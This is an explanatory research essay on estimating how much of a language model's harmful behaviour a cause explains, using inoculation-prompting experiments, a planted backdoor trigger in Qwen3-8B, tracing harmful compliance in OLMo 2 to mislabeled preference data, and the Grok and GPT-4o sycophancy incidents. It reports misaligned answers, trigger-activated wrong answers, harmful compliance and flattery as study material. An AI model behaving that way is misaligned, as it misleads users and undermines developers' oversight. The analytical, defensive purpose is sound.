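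Both rates also depend on a formatting cue. The 90 persona questions included an instruction to put the answer between two markers, and the researchers kept this instruction in the test. They found no unusual behavior without it. Few people would write such an instruction in ordinary use, so the model would give far fewer misaligned answers there.

Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models and excluded one in which inoculation had failed to suppress the persona. The 6% baseline therefore covers only models in which inoculation worked, and including the excluded model would probably have raised it.

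### Any change of prompt can change the answer

The 54% estimates the causal effect of adding this sentence to an empty system prompt. It does not show that inoculation gave the sentence its effect, because any new system prompt might have changed the answers. Dubiński and colleagues gave the same set of system prompts to persona models trained without inoculation. The rate of misaligned answers was 11% with no system prompt and ranged from 3% to 19% with the various system prompts, in no clear pattern. The prompts therefore changed the rate by up to 8 points in either direction, compared with 7 points for the trigger.

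Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in tests of bias in *Compared to What?*. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It also changed its answer to 14.1% when they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, so the first rate alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. If we treat the two rates as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is −2.4 to 4.0 points.

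They then repeated an earlier study in which two Llama models decided what care patients needed. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the writing more hesitant or more colorful. The researchers matched each edit with a harmless rewording that changed about the same share of the text, because larger edits change more answers. On one question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%. The edits differed significantly from the matched rewordings in only 5 of 120 tests, all of them for colorful writing and the smaller model.

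Repeating the original prompt measures only the randomness in the model's choice of words, so it is not a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit had an effect larger than that randomness, but 12 of the 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effects of rewording the prompt.

Comparing how many answers change can also miss a real effect. In the earlier potential-outcomes notation, the number that change in either direction is b + c, whereas the risk difference is b − c. Suppose a rewording changes 141 answers in 1,000, about half from harmless to harmful and half the other way, so the number of harmful answers stays nearly the same. A trigger that changes 149 answers, all from harmless to harmful, changes almost as many but adds 149 harmful answers.

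Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this when Qwen3-32B guessed whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording the biography did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by about 40% on average. The model was usually so confident that this shift did not change its answer.

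Testers can use the same approach for a suspected trigger by comparing it with 19 harmless system prompts of similar length. If the trigger is no different from those prompts, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the highest rate of harmful behavior, so producing the highest rate is evidence of a special effect at the usual 5% level. One harmless prompt would be far too few when rates range from 3% to 19%.

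Rewordings of the trigger are a poor control, because they may be triggers too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts that contained an invented word. Versions that replaced this word with English synonyms, or negated the whole prompt, often still produced misaligned answers. Subtracting the rate of misaligned answers under such rewordings would remove part of the effect that the testers want to measure. If the rewordings work as well as the original, the trigger is broader than one sentence.

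### Training prompts that differ from test prompts

A change of prompt also affects estimates of how well inoculation works. The inoculated model sees one prompt in training and another in the test, while the ordinary fine-tuned model may see the same prompt in both. Anything learned under one prompt may appear less often under another, whatever the first prompt meant. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which proposes a more selective method, notes that standard inoculation pairs every training response with the same prompt. A model can easily learn to depend on a fixed sentence like this.

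Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this in seven experiments. In most of them, they taught a small model one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one experiment, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted trait was playfulness. Using a fixed instruction to be playful during training suppressed both traits in the later test. When they instead used thousands of different wordings of the instruction, most of the French came back and the playfulness increased only slightly.

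They also trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In the insecure-code experiment, one of these prompts significantly reduced emergent misalignment. Training with Qwen's default system prompt (the source of the identity line in the earlier Qwen experiment) and testing with a different neutral prompt also reduced it significantly. But in a version of the Spanish experiment, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better. Riché and nielsrolf conclude that the mismatch between training and test prompts explains some of the apparent benefit of inoculation, but they could not say how much. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

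Another experiment, from August 2026, allows a rough estimate for one model. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice with different system prompts and then asked 41 questions unrelated to medicine, without any of those prompts:

| System prompt in training | Misaligned answers in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4% |
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | 3.6% |
| 2,500 rewordings of that instruction | 16.7% |
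| Irrelevant facts, such as one about mosquitoes in Iceland | 14.3% |

The malicious instruction lowered the rate by 33.8 points and the irrelevant facts lowered it by 23.1, so about two thirds of the reduction did not require a malicious instruction. The instruction's meaning alone does not explain the other third, because the 2,500 rewordings had nearly the same meaning and worked no better than the irrelevant facts. As a control, Riché and nielsrolf suggest three unrelated system prompts: one for training the ordinary model, one for training the inoculated model, and one for testing both.

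### Subtracting the effect in a clean model

To find out whether training turned a prompt into a trigger, testers can measure the effect of that prompt in a clean model too. Economists call this design *difference-in-differences*. Let s₀ and s₁ be the suspect model's rates of harmful answers without and with the trigger, and c₀ and c₁ the clean model's. The effect that is specific to the suspect model is

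$$D = (s_1 - s_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

Dividing D by s₁ gives its share of the suspect model's harmful answers when the trigger is present.

The August experiment shows why the second bracket matters. On the eight standard questions, the model inoculated with the malicious instruction gave no misaligned answers by default, but gave misaligned answers 36.8% of the time when the researcher restored the instruction. The untouched Qwen model did so 39.7% of the time under the same instruction and almost never under harmless prompts. D is therefore about −3 points, and the rise, which could be mistaken for hidden misalignment, is no evidence that training had created a trigger.

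The model trained with irrelevant facts gave the opposite result. Restoring the sentence about mosquitoes raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6%, while the untouched model's rate with that sentence was only 0.2%. D is about 22 points, or 97% of the misaligned answers. Four facts that were not in its training data, about subjects such as pianos and the Sahara, raised the rate to between 17% and 24%. If a tester used only the suspect model and chose these seemingly harmless facts as controls, the comparison would wrongly suggest that the mosquito sentence had no special effect.

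The choice of clean model determines what D measures, just as the choice of control did for insecure code. Testers can also choose a trigger that has no effect on the clean model, so that the second bracket is zero and a simple subtraction is enough. In one of their trivia experiments, Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt that drew no misaligned answers from either untouched model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, four test prompts gave identical rates before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, and afterwards the three with cues gave higher rates than the one without.

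An estimate calculated from four rates has more sampling error than one calculated from two. If all four rates are equally uncertain, testers need twice as many responses per condition for the same precision, or four times as many in total. A clean model with rates near zero adds very little error, so testers often need fewer responses than this.

### Differences and ratios

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the suspected training, the new prompt would have changed the suspect model's rate by as many percentage points as it changed the clean model's. Suppose a prompt raises the rate from 10% to 30% in the suspect model and from 2% to 6% in the clean one. The suspect model would then have reached 14% without the suspected training, so 16 of its 30 points (53%) are specific to it. But the prompt tripled the rate in both models. If we assume equal ratios instead of equal differences,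 the suspect model would have reached 30% anyway, and none of the 30 points are specific to it. Both assumptions can be true only in special cases.

Dubiński and colleagues report results that fit one assumption and not the other. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and on the teaching version, then tested it with ordinary questions and with a classroom setting. They did this twice, with slightly different sets of training examples:

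| Experiment | Training data | Ordinary questions | Classroom setting | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Insecure code | 57.7% | 64.1% | 6.4 points | 1.1 |
| First | Teaching version | 0.2% | 8.0% | 7.8 points | 40 |
| Second | Insecure code | 35.8% | 43.9% | 8.1 points | 1.2 |
| Second | Teaching version | 0.6% | 7.3% | 6.7 points | 12 |

Averaged over the two experiments, the classroom setting added 7.25 percentage points for both kinds of training. Someone who used the insecure-code model as the comparison and assumed that the setting should add the same number of points to both models would conclude that the teaching data had not made the classroom setting a trigger. If they assumed instead that the setting should multiply both rates by the same factor, they would expect only about 0.7% in the last row and attribute 90% of the 7.3% to the teaching data.

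GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code are a cleaner control. Their rate of harmful behavior stayed near zero with and without the classroom setting, so the setting does little by itself. The teaching data did create a trigger, and the insecure-code models probably learned a similar one, since their rate rose by the same amount.

The assumption of equal differences can be impossible to meet when starting rates are near 0% or 100%. Without inoculation, the persona models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers with no system prompt and in 0% with the sentence about unexpected characters. In the inoculated models, adding the sentence raised the rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. D is therefore about 131 points. This figure assumes that, without the effect of inoculation, the sentence would have lowered a rate of almost zero by 31 points, which is impossible because a rate can't be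 negative.

When the prompt also changes the clean model's behavior, testers can check which assumption is more plausible by trying several harmless changes of prompt on both models. Differences are a reasonable choice if these changes move both rates by a similar number of percentage points, and ratios are better if they multiply both rates by a similar factor. Economists similarly compare the trends of two groups before a policy takes effect. This check cannot prove that the suspected trigger would have followed the same pattern.

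### Causes that need each other

Harmful behavior often requires both a learned trigger and the training that created it, so the fractions attributable to each can add up to almost 200% and can't be treated as shares of a total.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a way to divide responsibility for an outcome between two risk factors. They use a Norwegian study in which lung cancer occurred in 0.12% of people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those exposed only to asbestos, and 4.51% of those with both exposures. For people with both, the attributable fraction is 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos, which add up to 164%.

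Their method assumes no confounding, that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and that neither exposure affects the other. Every patient with both exposures then belongs to one of five groups, and a symmetric rule assigns responsibility within each:

| The patient would get cancer | Smoking | Asbestos | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| With either exposure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
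| With smoking, but not with asbestos alone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With asbestos, but not with smoking alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Even with neither exposure | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Nobody knows which group a given patient belongs to, or even the exact size of most groups. The data show only that between 67% and 79% of these patients had cancers that needed both exposures. But the average responsibility does not depend on the unknown group sizes. If we replaced one patient whose cancer needed only smoking and one whose cancer needed only asbestos with one whose cancer needed both and one whose cancer either exposure alone would have caused, all four cancer rates would stay the same. The total responsibility would also stay the same, because it adds up to 100% for smoking and 100% for asbestos in each pair.

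If r₁₁ is the rate with both exposures, r₁₀ with smoking alone, r₀₁ with asbestos alone and r₀₀ with neither, smoking's share is

$$\frac{r_{11} + r_{10} - r_{01} - r_{00}}{2\,r_{11}} = \frac{4.51 + 0.95 - 0.67 - 0.12}{2 \times 4.51} = 51.77\%$$

Asbestos's share is 45.57%, by the same formula with the exposures swapped. The remaining 2.66% is the baseline, the share for cancers that would have occurred without either exposure. The formula is equivalent to averaging two differences. Smoking adds 0.83 points to the risk of someone without asbestos exposure and 3.84 points to the risk of someone with it. The average, 2.335 points, is 51.77% of 4.51.

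### Dividing the Qwen result

The same formula can divide the misaligned answers in the earlier Qwen experiment between the fine-tuning and the identity line. Averaged over prompts, the fine-tuned model's rates were 4.99% with the line and 2.08% without it, and the original model's rate was zero either way. The formula attributes (4.99 + 2.08)/(2 × 4.99), or 71%, of the misaligned answers to fine-tuning and the other 29% to the line. Calculated separately, the attributable fractions were 100% for fine-tuning and 58% for the line.

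The original model gave no misaligned answers, so every misaligned answer needed the fine-tuning. About 42% needed only the fine-tuning, and the other 58% needed both causes. The rule attributes all of the 42% and half of the 58% to fine-tuning.

These shares are uncertain because the rates are. Pooling all eligible responses, instead of averaging over prompts, gives 73% for fine-tuning and 27% for the line, and counting incoherent responses as harmless gives 76% and 24%. The line's share is half of its attributable fraction, so the earlier interval of 26% to 77% for that fraction implies roughly 13% to 39% for the share. If the original model's true rate were 0.46%, the upper limit found earlier, both with and without the line, the baseline would get about 9% of the responsibility, all of it taken from fine-tuning's share.

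The assumption that neither cause prevents misaligned answers is also doubtful for language models. Dubiński and colleagues found that adding more insecure code to GPT-4o's training data sometimes lowered the rate of misaligned answers to a particular question, even though the average over all questions rose.

Even if the four rates were measured perfectly, they would not determine how to divide the 58% that needed both causes. Splitting it equally is a convention. One could argue that the fine-tuning should get all of it, since the line was harmless in the original model, or that the line should, since anyone could have deleted that one sentence. The first choice makes the overall split between fine-tuning and the line 100% to 0%, and the second makes it 42% to 58%.

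Luo and colleagues show how much such choices change the shares for the lung cancer patients. A rule that treats exposure at work as more blameworthy moves the larger share from smoking to asbestos, with 56% to 57% for asbestos and 40% to 41% for smoking. Another rule assigns more to the patient's own vulnerability and raises the baseline share from 2.66% to 37%. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field.

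A cause's share also depends on how many causes we list. Suppose we count the content of the training data and the learning rate as two causes instead of one, and suppose the fine-tuning had no effect without both. If we then divide the 58% equally among three causes instead of two, the line's share falls from 29% to 19%, although the model hasn't changed.

A developer deciding what to fix should therefore use the separate fractions. Deleting the line would prevent about 58% of the misaligned answers that occur with it, and undoing the fine-tuning would prevent nearly all of them. The 71% and 29% do not predict the result of either change, but they are useful when two parties, such as the company that wrote the default system prompt and the developer who fine-tuned the model, must share a cost and have already agreed on a rule for splitting it.

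## OLMo 2: tracing harmful responses to training data

Dubiński and colleagues knew which of their training examples were harmful because they had chosen them. Developers of ordinary models usually don't know this. If a model starts complying with harmful requests after training on hundreds of thousands of examples, its developers have to find the examples responsible before they can estimate how much of the behavior those examples explain.

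Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this for a behavior that nobody had planted, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They studied OLMo 2 7B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and *checkpoints*, copies saved at different stages of training.

### Before and after preference training

The institute first fine-tuned OLMo 2 on examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), in which each example is a prompt with two responses, one accepted and one rejected. DPO makes the accepted response more probable relative to the rejected one by minimizing

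$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_{new}(a)}{P_{old}(a)} - \log\frac{P_{new}(r)}{P_{old}(r)}\right]\right)$$

Here a is the accepted response and r is the rejected one. P_old is the probability the model assigned to a response before DPO, and P_new is the probability it assigns now. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the new model stays to the old one.

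The DPO data contained 378,000 of these pairs. Models from a pool of 20 had answered each prompt, and GPT-4o had graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the accepted response, and another chosen at random became the rejected one.

After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if the user added a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The SFT checkpoint refused all 100 times. The DPO checkpoint complied 95 times out of 100, but always refused without the word limit.

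For DPO as a cause, the SFT checkpoint gives the baseline rate and the DPO checkpoint gives the exposed rate. The attributable fraction on this prompt is 100%, or at least 97% if the SFT checkpoint's true rate is 3%, the upper limit for zero in 100. The fraction is equally high for the word limit, because the behavior needed both DPO and the word limit.

For a broader test, the researchers took 120 prompts of this form from a collection of real conversations, sampled 100 responses to each, and used GPT-5-mini to judge them. The harmful response rate rose sharply between the two checkpoints, and it rose even more in a version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters.

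### Finding the suspect pairs

Comparing the checkpoints shows the effect of DPO as a whole. To find which preference pairs were responsible, the researchers built a *probe*, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the behavior. They generated harmful requests with Grok 4 and kept 150 where the DPO checkpoint complied only when the formatting instruction was present and the SFT checkpoint refused either way. For each prompt, they ran both checkpoints' responses through the SFT checkpoint and subtracted the average activity for the refusal from the average for the harmful answer. The probe is the average of these differences over the 150 prompts.

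They represented each training pair in the same way, by subtracting the activity for the rejected response from that for the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the probe's, with the closest matches first. In the top five pairs, the prompt asked for something explicit or insulting, the accepted response complied, and the rejected one refused.

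For comparison, they ranked the pairs by two other methods. One had GPT-5-mini score how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The other, LESS, compared the changes that different examples would make to the model's parameters. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

A high rank suggests that a pair contributed to the harmful responses but doesn't prove it. To test this, the researchers returned to the SFT checkpoint and repeated DPO after removing up to 30,000 of the top-ranked pairs or swapping their accepted and rejected labels. They also repeated DPO on the unmodified data, which gives a better comparison than the published DPO checkpoint because it uses the same software and settings as the other retrained models.

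### The fractions and their intervals

Goodfire reports that, compared with the unmodified rerun, removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut harmful responses by 63% and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. Both changes reduced harmful responses more with the probe's ranking than with the other two, except that the other two did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs.

These relative reductions are attributable fractions, with the unmodified rerun supplying the exposed rate. An interval also requires the rates themselves. Wizwand's *LLM Safety on Safety Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 1.66% as the probe's lowest harmful response rate. If that figure is for swapped labels, the unmodified rerun gave harmful responses about 7.5% of the time and the filtered model about 2.8%. The table uses these inferred rates:

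| Change to the DPO data | Approximate harmful rate | Attributable fraction | Interval, independent responses | Interval, correlation of 0.1 within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | | | |
| Top 30,000 pairs removed | 2.8% | 63% | 58% to 67% | 45% to 75% |
| Labels of those pairs swapped | 1.7% | 78% | 74% to 81% | 64% to 87% |
| Pairs from four source models removed | 1.2% | 84% | 81% to 87% | 72% to 91% |

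The narrower intervals ignore clustering by prompt, which may be strong here, since the DPO checkpoint complied 95% of the time on the prompt about a competitor, far above the average. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the interval for removal would widen to 11–85%, though using the same prompts for every model should narrow it somewhat. None of these intervals accounts for variation between seeds.

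For the last row of the table, the researchers looked for source models that had written many of the top-ranked accepted responses, then dropped every pair in which either response came from one of the four worst. If all 20 models had appeared equally often, this would have removed about 37% of the data, or roughly 140,000 pairs. The 84% may therefore be due to removing much more data as well as choosing pairs better. Each of four ranking methods also picked a different set of models, so the best result among them probably looks somewhat better than it would in a new test.

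### Why remove random examples too

Removing any 30,000 pairs leaves less data to train on, which might reduce harmful behavior if that behavior grows with the amount of training. Goodfire therefore also retrained the model with 30,000 random pairs removed. The difference in harmful behavior between the two retrained models shows how much more the suspect pairs contributed than an average set of that size.

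The difference can be large. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then removed half of the 12,000 examples, chosen by various methods, and retrained:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Misaligned answers | Fraction against no removal | Fraction against random removal |
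|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72% | | |
| At random | 13.94% | 26% | |
| EK-FAC, a gradient-based method | 12.15% | 35% | 13% |
| Similarity of internal activity | 6.14% | 67% | 56% |
| Probe | 2.65% | 86% | 81% |
| Language model as judge | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Removing the training examples that EK-FAC selected reduced misaligned answers by a third, but removing random examples produced most of that reduction, so only the remaining 13% seems attributable to EK-FAC's selection. With about 800 answers per model, the interval for that 13% runs from roughly −12% to 32%, even if we treat the answers as independent.

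Random removal is an imperfect control because it also deletes some of the responsible examples. Here it removed about half of the bad financial advice. In the OLMo 2 experiment it would have removed only about 8% of the responsible pairs, so the comparison with random removal should come closer to the full effect of the suspected pairs.

Rosser and Lee then tried the same approach on ordinary habits that a newer model, OLMo 3, picks up during a shortened version of SFT. For most habits, removing the top-ranked 10% of examples worked no better than removing a random 10%; refusal was the main exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet filtering did not make the model use such phrases less often. Deleting all bold formatting from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text.

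The researchers suspect that the model already had most of these habits and that almost any chat training brings them out. When they trained it only on coding problems, many of the habits still appeared. So a stage of training can account for most of a behavior even if no small part of its data does. If many sets of examples could each produce a habit alone, removing any one set changes nothing, and the fractions of the behavior attributed to each set add up to far less than 100%.

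### Removing and swapping ask different questions

The model learned nothing from pairs the researchers removed, but it learned the opposite preference from pairs whose labels they swapped. At the start of DPO, P_new equals P_old, so a swapped pair pushes the model as hard as the original, but in the other direction. Swapping therefore changes the initial push by twice as much as removal does. The effect on harmful responses could not also double, because twice 63% is more than 100%.

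The 63% figure is the better measure of how much harm came from having these pairs in the dataset. The extra 15 points from swapping come from teaching the model to refuse, which could also suppress harmful behavior it learned elsewhere.

The 78% figure is the better estimate of what would have happened with correct labels. The researchers suggest that many of the top pairs were mislabeled because GPT-4o had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. But some of the 30,000 ranked pairs probably had correct labels, and swapping those teaches the model to prefer worse answers. The model trained on swapped labels did slightly worse at school mathematics, while the one trained on filtered data did not.

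### Scores that avoid retraining

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it and train the model again. Doing this for every example in the OLMo 2 data would take 378,000 training runs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions of this test need hundreds of runs. Researchers therefore use *influence* scores, which estimate each example's effect from calculations on an existing model.

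A simple influence score uses gradients. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase it fastest. If B measures the harmful behavior and ℓ is the loss on one training example, a small training step of size η on that example changes B by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx -\eta\,\nabla B \cdot \nabla \ell$$

The minus sign appears because training moves the parameters to lower the loss. If the step also increases B, the example promotes the harmful behavior. Classic *influence functions* instead estimate where the parameters would settle if the example had slightly more weight and training continued to its optimum.

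These scores estimate the effect of tiny changes to one example. Adding up the scores of 30,000 examples gives their total effect only if the examples act independently, and redundant examples do not. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best at every task and that ordinary classifiers sometimes did as well as attribution methods.

Methods also disagree because they estimate different counterfactuals, as Li, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (September 2026). They define an influence score by three choices: the behavior it measures, the change it makes to the training example, and the training that follows. They tested these choices on an image classifier simple enough for exact calculation. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings, and a single training step gave a ranking almost unrelated to the one from full re-optimization.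 More accurate calculations would not make such rankings agree.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues also planted a trigger in Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned the model on science questions, about a tenth of which taught it to give a particular wrong answer when the trigger appeared in a certain context. Other examples contained the trigger in a different context and had correct answers. The trigger produced the wrong answer 80.9% of the time in the intended context, while accuracy on control questions stayed at about 94%.

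The researchers then ranked the examples with TracIn, which adds up gradient comparisons from several points in training. When they measured the behavior by the model's score for the answer itself, 95% of the examples ranked in the top 5% were poisoned. When they used the average loss over the whole response, only 57% were, because the explanation accompanying each answer diluted the signal.

Retraining without the top tenth of examples from the better ranking reduced the trigger's success rate to about 5%. The attributable fraction for the removed examples is therefore about 94%. Some of the remaining 5% may be ordinary mistakes, since the model also got about 6% of the control questions wrong. About a sixth of the poisoned examples probably remained in the training data, so the trigger seems to have needed more than that to work.

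### Attributing behavior to a stage of training

Investigators can measure DPO's immediate effect by comparing the checkpoints from just before and just after it. To measure how an earlier stage affected the final model, they would have to skip that stage and repeat everything that followed. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the result without retraining. It defines a stage's effect as the difference between the final model's behavior and the behavior it would have shown without that stage's updates.

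Their method starts with the shift in the parameters that each update in the stage caused. It then estimates how later updates enlarged or reduced that shift, and how much the surviving part changed the final behavior. For a stage S, the estimate is

$$\hat\tau_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla\gamma(\theta_K) \cdot E_t$$

Here γ is the behavior, θ_K is the final parameters, and E_t is the estimated effect of update t on those parameters. This is a first-order approximation, which treats every curve as a straight line near the actual course of training. The upper limit on its error grows with the square of the stage's initial effect on the model and exponentially with the amount of training that follows. The method is therefore most reliable for small, late stages and least reliable for large, early ones such as pretraining.

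To check the estimates, the researchers retrained models with one stage skipped and compared the predicted effect on each test item with the actual effect. The correlation averaged 0.95 for a small network that read handwritten digits. For a Gemma 3 language model that classified toxic comments, it was between 0.86 and 0.98 across three stages. On celebrity photographs, it ranged from 0.55 for the first stage to 0.84 for the last.

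A high correlation shows that the method puts effects in roughly the right order, but not that it gets their size right. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be perfect. An attributable fraction depends on the size of the effect. If γ is the logarithm of a response's probability and a stage raised γ by τ, the fraction for that response is 1 − exp(−τ). If the true effect is 1.4 but the estimate is 0.7, the estimated fraction is about 50% when it should be about 75%. Zhang and colleagues also say it is an open question whether the method will work for large models.

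### How much fine-tuning contributed to one response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, offer a percentage for a single prompt. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which adds a list of numbers (a vector) to a running total. At each layer of the fine-tuned model, they calculate what the corresponding layer of the original model would have added to the same running total. They attribute this part to pretraining and the rest to fine-tuning. After adding up each part over all layers at the last token of the prompt, they calculate

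$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \text{fine-tuning part} \rVert}{\lVert \text{pretraining part} \rVert + \lVert \text{fine-tuning part} \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The score is useful for studying *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Three kinds of jailbreak lowered TuCo in all seven models tested, and it was lower when the attack succeeded. This suggests that jailbreaks work partly by weakening the influence of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning part also affects behavior: making it 25% larger in a Llama 2 model increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%.

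A TuCo of 30% does not mean that fine-tuning had a 30% chance of having caused the response. The score measures the size of a contribution, not whether the response would have been different without it. Consider an invented model with only two internal numbers, which answers harmfully whenever the second is positive:

| Pretraining part | Fine-tuning part | Total | TuCo | Response without fine-tuning | Probability of causation |
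|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, −1) | (0, 2) | (100, 1) | 2% | Harmless | 100% |
| (0, 1) | (100, 0) | (100, 1) | 99% | Harmful | 0% |

Fine-tuning's contribution in the first row is tiny but changes the answer, while its contribution in the second row is huge but has no effect on the answer. Real models are more complicated, but they can also have this mismatch between the size of a contribution and its effect.

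TuCo also depends only on the prompt, so a harmful answer and a harmless answer to the same prompt get the same score. Its pretraining part differs from what the original model would have done alone, because earlier fine-tuned layers have already changed the input to each later layer. An investigator who has both models can instead run each one on the prompt many times and use the two rates of harmful answers to bound the probability of causation.

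A method from OpenAI comes closer to a counterfactual for a single response. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) estimate how much less probable a response would become if one of the model's internal features returned to its average level. This estimate is also a first-order approximation, so they check it by changing the feature and generating new responses. They strengthen the feature in a well-behaved model to test whether it is sufficient to produce misaligned answers, and suppress it in a misaligned model to test whether it is necessary for them. Strengthening one feature, associated with provocative political writing, increased misalignment by 53%.

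## Grok and GPT-4o: behavior that changed after an update

Researchers could retrain OLMo 2 because its developers published the training data. After an incident with a commercial chatbot, outsiders usually have only the company's account of what it changed and when. The accounts of three incidents in 2025 each give a cause, but none includes the rate of the behavior before the change, so nobody outside the companies can calculate an attributable fraction.

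### Three incidents in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly through an account on the social network X. For a few hours starting on May 14, 2025, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok provided them but added a monologue about attacks on white farmers.

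The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and that the company had reversed it.

xAI did not publish how often Grok gave such replies before or after the change. For the baseball question this hardly matters. Chatbots almost never answer such questions with a speech about South Africa, so the baseline is close to zero and the attributable fraction is close to 100%. The missing rate matters more for things Grok might have said anyway. Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll that week, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was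 responsible.

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases without provocation. In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had brought old instructions back into use. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. The company blamed three passages instructing Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said it had found them through "multiple ablations" (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes) "and experiments". It did not publish the test prompts or the rate of harmful replies with and without each passage.

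The timing alone does not identify this update as the cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Musk gave another explanation on July 12, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces. He complained that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. The explanations are compatible, because a harmful reply may have needed both the instructions and a model inclined to follow them.

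OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of response that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off,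 but no test in the release process measured sycophancy.

GPT-4o was clearly already sycophantic before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI went back to a version from March. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. If it is the control, the attributable fraction covers only the flattery added in April, which would leave out much of what the plaintiffs in the GPT-4o lawsuits complain about.

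OpenAI may still be able to calculate that fraction. Its trial with a small group of users was an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. If OpenAI assigned the users at random and kept their conversations, one judge could score both groups' conversations for sycophancy. Users of the new version were more likely to come back each day, so the fairest comparison would use only each person's first conversation in the test.

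### A harmless habit with better data

OpenAI published more figures about a harmless habit, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. If that is a rate per response, mentions became 2.75 times as frequent, and the attributable fraction for the new model is 1 − 1/2.75, or 64%. Use of "gremlin" rose by 52%, which gives an attributable fraction of 34% on the same assumption.

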